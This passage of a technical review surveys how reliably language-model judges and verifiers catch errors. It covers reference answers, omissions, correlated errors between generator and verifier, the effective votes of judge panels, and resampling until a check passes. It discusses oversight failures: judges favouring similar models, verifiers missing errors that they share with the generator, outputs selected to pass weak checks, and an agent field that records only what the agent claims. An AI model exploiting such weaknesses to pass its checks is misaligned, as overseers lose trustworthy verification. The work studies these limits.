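| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. Kappa depends on how many of the responses are right, so comparing figures along a row is safer than comparing them down a column. Agreement was also lower on questions the judge couldn't answer in a second task, which avoids this problem because the judge picks between two responses, exactly one of which is right. GPT-4o's agreement on that task was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on the rest.

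The paired task also tested judges that wrote their own answer first and used it as the reference. All five did better on questions they could answer, but on the others, four did worse and one stayed slightly below chance. GPT-4o rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the ones it couldn't, though some of the smaller changes among the judges are within the margin of error. Telling a judge to solve the problem first therefore makes it more dependent on its own ability, which is a disadvantage for a weak verifier.

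A correct reference from someone else made far more difference than a better judge. With human references, the small Qwen model agreed with the markers more than GPT-4o did without references. The reference can also come from a model, as long as a person has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with human ones. Agreement fell to 0.21 with references that people had subtly altered to be wrong, while an unrelated reference from another question did not lower agreement overall.

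Reference answers are sometimes wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were incorrect or supported by invalid reasoning.

Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped reference answers for different ones and found that judges often failed to apply references that conflicted with their prior knowledge. This may happen less with ordinary references, since swapped ones can look absurd. Ignoring the reference occasionally helped in *No Free Labels*, where a judge identified an altered reference as wrong and marked the response correctly.

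### Errors that fit with everything after them

A judge can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer, because both conflicting statements are in the solution. An omission is harder to spot because the judge has to think of the missing possibility without being shown it. In GPT-4o's solution to the prime-number problem, one case is missing, but every step after the omission follows from what came before.

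Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for obvious errors: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and failure to reach an answer. The share of wrong answers with at least one of these errors fell as the generators got stronger.

This matches the fall in detection, but GPT-4.1-mini is itself a judge. If polished writing makes contradictions harder for judges to detect, GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some too, which would make the trend look steeper than it is. It did at least have the information that every answer was wrong. A more direct test would repair the slips in a weak model's solutions, leave the main error in place, and see whether judges start to miss it.

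*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. The gap appears in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. Models were more reliable at accepting right solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small, local errors in nearly correct solutions. Explicit judging criteria improved their accuracy.

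On multiple-choice questions, a judge should be able to check answers at least as accurately as it solves the questions. It can answer each question itself and accept the proposed option only if it matches its own answer. Its verdict is then right whenever its own answer is right, and it also correctly rejects some wrong options when its own answer is wrong. A judge that does worse than this must sometimes be failing to use an answer it could have found, perhaps because it has seen the proposed one. The argument doesn't apply to programs, since two very different programs can both be correct.

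Verifiers also miss small errors when they judge scientific writing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether a claim went further than its evidence. They then made tiny edits to the claims, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it, though they kept it after 94.5% of the edits that should not have. They were better at noticing when a claim covered more situations ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it sounded more certain ("substantially and consistently improves" instead of "may improve").

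These rates depend on the cutoff Chen and colleagues used to turn the judges' graded scores into verdicts. That cutoff kept the verdicts unchanged on at least 90% of the harmless edits. A more sensitive cutoff would catch more of the real changes but also raise more false alarms.

### Missing facts, missing evidence and long work

A judge that reasons perfectly can still miss an error if it doesn't know a relevant fact. One question in *No Free Labels* concerns a two-year telephone lease, with $3,000 paid up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. International accounting rules allow a simplified treatment for low-value items, which spreads the $21,000 evenly over the lease and gives an expense of $7,875 for the first nine months. A judge that has never heard of this exemption can easily check the arithmetic, but not whether it was the right calculation to do. This is probably one reason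 Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from checking on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

In other cases, the fact the judge needs is in a document it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who wanted to know what people typically pay to build another story onto a home. The system found three passages and answered that none of them gave a price, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is understandable, since a careful system should usually admit when it doesn't know something. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error and quoted the range.

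A more capable judge didn't make up for missing source documents. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a benchmark of claims that come with source documents. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

A correct reference answer was a poor substitute for the source when many answers were acceptable. On news summaries, a judge shown a reference summary without the article did no better than one shown neither. Showing the judge the article improved its precision, but adding a reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A good summary can leave out something the reference includes, so a difference between the two isn't evidence of an error. A reference did help on questions with a single answer, as it did in *No Free Labels*.

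The judge missed more errors when it lacked the source than when it had to search for it among other documents. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of real errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge found 98% as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source as with all of it.

Those tests changed the amount of evidence and not the length of the work under review, and long work brings a difficulty of its own. Suppose that a judge wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps and rejects a solution if it objects to any step. It will accept about 90% of sound ten-step solutions, but only 13% of sound solutions with 200 steps. To be any use on the long ones, it has to object less readily, and it will then let more real errors through. (These numbers are made up, and objections are unlikely to be independent from one step to the next, which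 would soften the effect.)

### Judges that reject too much

Some judges lean toward accepting answers, and others toward rejecting them. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a language model checking answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers it was tested on were right answers that researchers had deliberately corrupted, so the 2.0% figure may understate how often it accepts wrong answers.

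When the strict verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right increase by a factor of about 30, compared with about 2.5 for the language model. The two tests used different answers, so the exact ratio between these factors is not reliable. Someone who can generate many candidates and needs only one right answer might prefer the strict verifier, even though it rejects two in five right answers.

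*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that a judge for legal question answering was stricter than human raters. Measured against their ratings, it wrongly rejected 10.8% of all responses, or 15% of the right answers, and wrongly accepted 0.9%, or about 3% of the wrong ones. Many of the disputed answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge. GPT-5.5 similarly objects to conventional omissions in valid proofs, and programs that compare final answers often reject correct ones because of their format.

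Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. In the simple model above, a strict judge has a low *a*, so it misses few errors even on problems it can't solve. But it also rejects right answers on those problems, and its balanced accuracy stays the same. Making a weak verifier stricter replaces missed errors with rejected right answers, unless the verifier also gets better at telling right from wrong.

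### Do models know what they can check?

A weak verifier would do less harm if it could recognize the cases it can't handle and pass them on. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested the related ability to distinguish conditions that a fixed procedure can settle from those that need judgment. A few lines of code can check "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", but somebody has to decide what counts as adequate to check "The disclosure is adequate". An AI agent working in finance or healthcare has to follow many rules of both kinds, so the rules need to be sorted.

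Rhodes gave 832 such conditions to Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. On clear cases, the four models' answers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between 0.92 and 0.99. Kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Llama and Sonnet tended to classify a fixed check as sufficient when it wasn't, and GPT-4o and Opus tended to make the opposite mistake.

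All four models tended to choose fixed checks for the rules of a credit agent in actual use. GPT-4o wrongly labeled 71% of the conditions that require judgment in these rules as checkable by a fixed procedure, compared with 1% in the regulatory text. The wording of the rules may explain the difference. For example, the agent must not set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so reading it shows only what the agent claims, even though the rule sounds checkable by a simple lookup.

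Asking several models didn't solve the problem, because they made the same mistake. When all four said a fixed check would do for one of the agent's rules, they were right 83% of the time, compared with the 67% of all the agent's rules for which a fixed check would do. More detailed instructions made the models agree more on the regulatory text but didn't make them reliable. In the 71 conditions where the instructions turned disagreement into consensus, the consensus was right 58% of the time. Always answering "a fixed check will do" would have been right 75% of the time.

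Rhodes also tried writing the check that each of the agent's rules implied and testing how it behaved, including whether it relied on fields the agent could write. This caught five of the seven conditions the models had unanimously but wrongly called checkable. But it approved fewer checks overall, so it replaced 27% of the calls to a judge, while unanimous agreement would have replaced 56%.

The evidence on the agent's rules is thin because it covers only 73 conditions from a single agent, 24 of which needed judgment. A language model also supplied most of the "correct" labels for the regulatory text, although the models disagreed about as much on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted. A model that is bad at sorting conditions by type could still be better at knowing when its own verdict is likely to be wrong. A newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later was no improvement, wrongly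 calling 92% of the judgment conditions in the agent's rules checkable. Such mistakes are hard to notice afterward, because once a system has assigned a condition to a fixed check, nothing prompts it to send that condition to a judge or a person.

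## Errors that the generator and the verifier share

A verifier can miss an error only on questions the generator gets wrong, and its accuracy on all questions can be a poor guide to how it does on those. Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions and each gets 80 right. One then acts as the generator and the other as the verifier.

| | Verifier's own answer right | Verifier's own answer wrong | Total |
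|---|---|---|---|
| Generator right | 74 (64) | 6 (16) | 80 |
| Generator wrong | 6 (16) | 14 (4) | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The figures in parentheses show what to expect if the two models' errors were independent. The verifier would then be wrong on 4 of the generator's 20 errors, the same 20% rate as everywhere else. In the example, it is wrong on 14 of them.

Error correlation puts this tendency on a scale. Multiply the two cells in which the models are both right or both wrong, subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

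*r* = (74 × 14 − 6 × 6) / √(80 × 20 × 80 × 20) = 0.625

The result is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts an answer only if the answer matches its own, and that when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors (*r* = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 92.5% |
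| Miss rate | 12% | 42% |
| Correct verdicts | 81.6% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy after checking | 96.4% | 89.8% |

The verifier that shares the generator's errors has higher overall accuracy because it rejects fewer correct answers. But the answers it accepts are nearly 7 points less accurate, so choosing a verifier by overall accuracy would select the worse one.

Two completely different models can also share an error, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of agents. If both rely on the same outdated document, they will agree on a wrong answer.

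### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues tested whether it helps to use a verifier from a different model family than the generator. Their 37 models had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from seven families, such as the various sizes of Llama 3. On each of nine benchmarks, a model could check its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families.

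Better solvers were generally better verifiers. However, miss rates rose with solving ability when models checked their own answers or those of other models in the same family, and fell slightly when they checked answers from other families. The verification gain was largest when models checked other families' answers and smallest when they checked their own, in which case it didn't grow with solving ability.

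Some of this pattern may come from the generator's strength rather than its family. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is also strong, and strong generators' errors are harder for any verifier to catch. The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, consist mostly of strong models, while the models they check from other families include weaker ones from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The family labels are also rough. Lu and colleagues count a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, as a different family from the finished model built on it, so some pairs labeled cross-family are closely related.

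Another of their tests measures similarity directly. For twelve models, they converted every solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and averaged how close two models' embeddings were on the same problems. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both in the 24 same-family pairs and in the 108 cross-family pairs. In the cross-family pairs, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This is better evidence than the family comparison, though it doesn't fully separate similarity from strength. Correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble one another, so low similarity to a good verifier may partly indicate a weak generator.

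Lu and colleagues suggest a further reason why strong models gain so little from checking their own solutions: the models have already checked them while writing them. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors that remain in a Qwen3 solution have usually survived one check by Qwen3, so we would expect many to survive another.

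Training for reasoning had a similar effect. It raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by about 35 points on average, but the models also missed a larger share of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking. They gained much more from checking the answers of other model families.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

A verifier that works out its own answer misses an error when it makes the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

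When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict.

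Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict without having anything unusual in common, because a good multiple-choice question has at least one plausible wrong option. The reason they agree doesn't affect the number of misses, since the verifier accepts the wrong answer either way, but it matters a lot for the remedy, because a verifier from another company may accept the same option.

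In regressions by Kim and colleagues, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the increase was about 13 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increase was about 7 points for a shared company, about 5 for the same difference in accuracy, and 8 for a shared architecture.

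Wrong answer keys can inflate miss rates, and they also make models appear to share errors, because every model that gets such a question right is counted as making the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, though. Of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, most had a sound official answer.

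Kim and colleagues also tested the simplest possible judge, a model whose own answers replace the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as right. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A weak verifier of this kind therefore accepts the errors it shares with a strong generator and rejects many of the right answers that make the generator strong.

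### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a single number for how alike two models' mistakes are. They started from an existing measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with the share expected by chance from their accuracies:

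(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In the two-by-two example the observed share is 0.88 and the expected share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which gives 0.625 again. (It equals the error correlation because the two models are equally accurate.)

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident the models are, so a model that puts 51% on an option looks the same as one that puts 99% on it. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the form of the equation and changes what goes into it. The observed part becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. The expected part is

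*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and *n* is the number of options. (If *n* varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(*n* − 1).)

In the example, with four options and fully confident models, CAPA is 0.65 if the models always choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and 0.49 if they do so 60% of the time. Error consistency is 0.625 in both cases, although a verifier that compares answers would miss far more errors in the first case.

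Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favor models similar to themselves. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to calculate similarity, and nine judges marked the other answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (correlations from 0.35 to 0.65).

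For example, as a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When shown the multiple-choice options, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 41% of the questions correctly and the Llama model 51%. If neither model did better without the options, the judge must have accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least a third of the Llama model's. These minimums don't establish how far apart the two miss rates were. The acceptance rates also combine right and wrong answers, and a judge that shares a model's errors will accept more of its right answers too, as in the two-by-two example.

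Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Neither study includes models from 2026.

If similarity is the problem, a verifier that differs from the generator might be useful even if it is no stronger. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a check that takes very little compute. A second model reads the generator's answer without giving a verdict, and the check measures how improbable the words are under that model. On MMLU, wrong answers scored as more improbable than right ones 73% of the time, where 50% is chance. Using the generator's own uncertainty instead gave 59%.

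On MMLU, how useful this signal was had no clear relationship with how much more accurate the second model was. Gorbett and Jana take this to mean that, for knowledge questions, how different the two models are matters more than how strong the second one is. That is plausible, but they tested only about fifteen pairs of small models, too few to rule out a moderate effect of strength. In one of their best pairs, Qwen-7B read answers by OLMo-7B, and the two models differed by about 15 points in accuracy despite being the same size. A stronger second model did help on open-ended trivia questions.

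### How many votes a panel is worth

A common way to get a different opinion is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, provided that every judge is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated.

If the judges' errors are correlated, a panel carries less information than its size suggests. To see how much less, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. Suppose that there are *k* judges, that each judge's score has variance *v*, and that every pair of judges has error correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average score adds up *k* variances of *v* and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rv*, divided by *k*²:

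*v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For *n* independent judges it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing ten people from one household reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models used as judges. They came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula's denominator is then 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so the nine judges provide 9 / 4.128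 = 2.18 effective votes.

Adding judges doesn't help much. At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and the limit for any number of judges is 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli found similar values on two related datasets (2.35 and 2.48) and on RewardBench (1.99), where the judge picks the better of two responses. Changing the prompt's wording had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the figure on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

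All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. When the judges gave a unanimous answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence of correctness than it appeared.

Using judges from different families did little to fix this. The average correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than an average panel of seven.

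Nine effective votes is an unrealistic standard for nine models, however, because some items are harder for everyone. Kohli estimated what ten people would be worth by drawing labels at random from the hundred for each item. Although these draws were independent, they came to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because errors cluster on ambiguous items. Scaled to nine people, that is about 5.5 votes on MNLI. The nine models' 2.18 effective votes were therefore worth about 40% as much as the votes of nine people, compared with 24% when measured against nine full votes.

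For a verifier, the relevant correlation is between judges' errors on wrong answers. Suppose two judges each miss 40% of wrong answers, and an answer must pass both. If their misses were independent, 16% of wrong answers would get past both. If the correlation between their misses were 0.391, about 25% would (0.4² + 0.391 × 0.4 × 0.6). Adding the second judge would then lower the miss rate by 15 percentage points instead of 24. Kohli's correlations combine all kinds of error, so they give only a rough idea of how many wrong answers would get past both judges in practice.

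### Thirty-two judges, and the best single one

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They sampled 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets in the same way. The panels were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's panels of nine. By the same formula, the average correlation was 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panels. This increase fits the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, but the larger panel also has up to five models from one company, which could have contributed.

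Li and colleagues object to treating "two votes" as the value of a panel for every purpose. Someone who wants to know how opinion divides on an item, and not only which label is most common, needs the panel's split between labels to match the split among the hundred people. The 32 judges matched it about as closely as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people would. A third measure, of how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, gave values between 4.2 and 6.5. These higher figures don't mean that the panel is more accurate, because a panel can score well on variety while its average remains far from human opinion.

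Both studies also compared the panel's majority verdict with the most accurate judge on it:

| Dataset | Kohli, nine judges | Kohli, best judge | Li and colleagues, 32 judges | Li and colleagues, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | not tested | not tested |

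Kohli's panel never did meaningfully better than its best member, and the panel of 32 did so only on SNLI. This comparison puts panels at a disadvantage, because identifying the best member requires the correct labels. The average member is a fairer baseline when the best judge is unknown. The panel of 32 beat its average member by 2 to 5 points, and Kohli's panel beat its own by about 4 points on MNLI.

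Li and colleagues also found that the choice of judges on a panel matters more than their number. They started with the seven most accurate judges on each dataset and tried replacing up to two of them. The best resulting panels scored 74.5%, 88.6% and 94.6%, 1 to 3 points better than the best single judge. The replacement judges ranked only between 11th and 32nd in accuracy, but they made errors on different items. These gains are probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. Kohli gained little from keeping all nine judges and weighting their votes.

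### Low overlap on agent tasks

Other evidence suggests that good verifiers make quite different errors. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had models check whether research reports and coding agents' logs met individual requirements. Among GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average overlap between two models' errors was only 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the logs.

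The contrast with the panel studies comes partly from the measure. If overlap is the number of items both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, models that make few errors will have a low overlap even if their errors are clearly related. The table below gives estimates of the correlations implied by the two figures, treating the models' balanced accuracy as plain accuracy.

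| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Overlap found | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| Overlap if errors were unrelated | 4% | 7% |
| Overlap if *r* were 0.391, as on MNLI | 28% | 31% |
| Estimated *r* | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On this reading, the overlap is about three or four times what would be expected by chance, and three such judges are equivalent to about two effective votes. At Kohli's correlation, they would be equivalent to 1.7. If overlap instead means the share of one model's errors that another repeats, the correlation is only about 0.09, which conflicts much more strongly with the panel studies.

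The tasks could explain some of the remaining difference. Coding logs in this study average 49,000 tokens, so a judge can easily overlook something, and two judges may overlook different things. A pair of short sentences leaves little to overlook, so errors are more likely to come from how the models interpret the language, and they may interpret it in similar ways.

The labels also differ in ambiguity, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, while Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. If a narrow majority of people chose one label and all the models chose another, that counts as a shared error, though the models may only share an opinion. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30. Ambiguity therefore seems to account for some of the correlation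 on MNLI, but not most of it.

The average correlation was still 0.44 on RewardBench, where it is harder to explain away because the labels are fixed and the panel was right 93% of the time.

Checking individual requirements doesn't guarantee low overlap in errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. For the 84 ratings that a decision model called Jev got wrong most confidently, they looked at how three language models had rated the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong rating in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. With a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the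 most accurate single judge.

The 96% figure is extreme because it covers only Jev's most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its rating 9 to 34 points more often than expected, depending on the material. Most of these items are also ratings on a scale, such as ratings of essay quality. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, every judge would differ from the human ratings in the same direction.

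Their result conflicts with *Theoria* (2026), in which verifiers built in different ways did make different errors. The Theoria system checks a solution as a series of rewriting steps, and its errors overlapped by only 14% to 36% with those of two judges that read solutions as a whole. For 13 of the 15 problems, at least one of the three methods was right. Fifteen problems are very little evidence, though, and a user still wouldn't know which verifier was right. Accepting only the answers that both Theoria and one of the judges approved raised precision by 4 to 5 points, to about 95%, but left more than half of the problems without an accepted answer.

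None of these studies ran the same judges on both short classification items and long agent logs with the same measure of correlation, so their disagreement is unresolved. A measure of overall overlap can also hide the errors that matter most for verification. On the coding logs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to be too lenient. Strict and lenient judges make opposite kinds of error, which can hardly overlap, but the two lenient judges could still be missing many of the same wrong answers.

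## What happens when answers are selected or trained to pass the check

In most of the experiments so far, the verifier checked each answer once, and the verdict had no effect on what the generator wrote. Many systems instead let the generator try again until the verifier accepts an answer, or train the generator on the verdicts. Both give the generator many chances to make an error that the verifier misses.

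Suppose a generator can't solve a problem, and the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong answers. If the generator can try up to 20 times and the verifier's misses are independent, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The miss rate per answer is still 10%, but it is now a poor guide to how often the user ends up with a wrong answer.

### The limit of resampling

As before, let *p* be the generator's accuracy, *a* the verifier's acceptance rate and *m* its miss rate. An attempt is right and accepted with probability *pa*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*m*. Otherwise the verifier rejects it. The total probability of acceptance is therefore

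*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*

The chance that the verifier accepts at least one of *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. If the three rates stay the same from one attempt to the next, earlier rejections have no bearing on the attempt that finally passes, so it is right with probability *pa*/*s*. Multiplying the two gives the chance of ending up with a right answer:

(*pa*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, which leaves

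*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

This is the verifier's precision, which Lu and colleagues use to define the verification gain. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts at least one, but they can't raise the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Take a generator that is right 20% of the time and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt would be right | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with no answer |
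|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 43% | 57% | under 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 43% | 57% | under 1% |

Results stop improving after about ten attempts. The generator could nearly always produce a right answer eventually, but the system usually stops earlier, at a wrong answer that passes the check.

The calculation treats all problems as equally hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for a single problem, then averages it over problems of different difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average competition mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem were that hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. On such problems, further attempts add few right answers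 and many chances for the verifier to accept a wrong one.

### Programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, stated the limit earlier and tested it on short programs. They used the test suites of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, then ran the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which of the passing programs were correct. A program that passes the larger suite also passes the original one, so the original suite accepts every correct program and its only errors are incorrect programs that it passes.

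Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suite more often. For some models, no amount of resampling would match the accuracy that GPT-4o reached with one attempt. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. They gave a right program a value of 1 and a wrong one a penalty of up to 8, and assumed computing was free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

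The best number of attempts can be as small as five because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The formula above can't produce such a number because its rates are fixed. Every accepted answer then has the same chance of being right, so another attempt is either always or never worth making. For the Code Llama and Command models, passing programs became less reliable much more gradually and the best number of attempts was much higher, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

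Iyengar later examined 17 models on HumanEval+ and found what looks like the opposite pattern. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the miss rate. The two findings can both be true. At these miss rates, if the weaker model were right 10% of the time and the stronger one 85% (made-up figures), about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger model's. The weaker model's figure would be higher because it writes many more wrong programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of them.

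A verifier can miss more errors from a stronger generator without being worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Iyengar also looked at 19 reward models that scored mathematics answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model. That model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. Someone who knows which answers are right can correct for this by adjusting the passing score, but not with a verifier such as a test suite, which has no passing score to adjust.

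Checking each answer several times raises the limit only if the miss rate falls by a larger proportion than the acceptance rate. Using eight language-model judges, Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority accepted slightly more of the right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) and more of the wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so final accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points when the generator had 64 attempts.

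Resampling also leaves errors that an automatic check can't detect. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marks with human marks and found that the gap between them persisted however many solutions the models generated. The share of false positives was higher on harder benchmarks.

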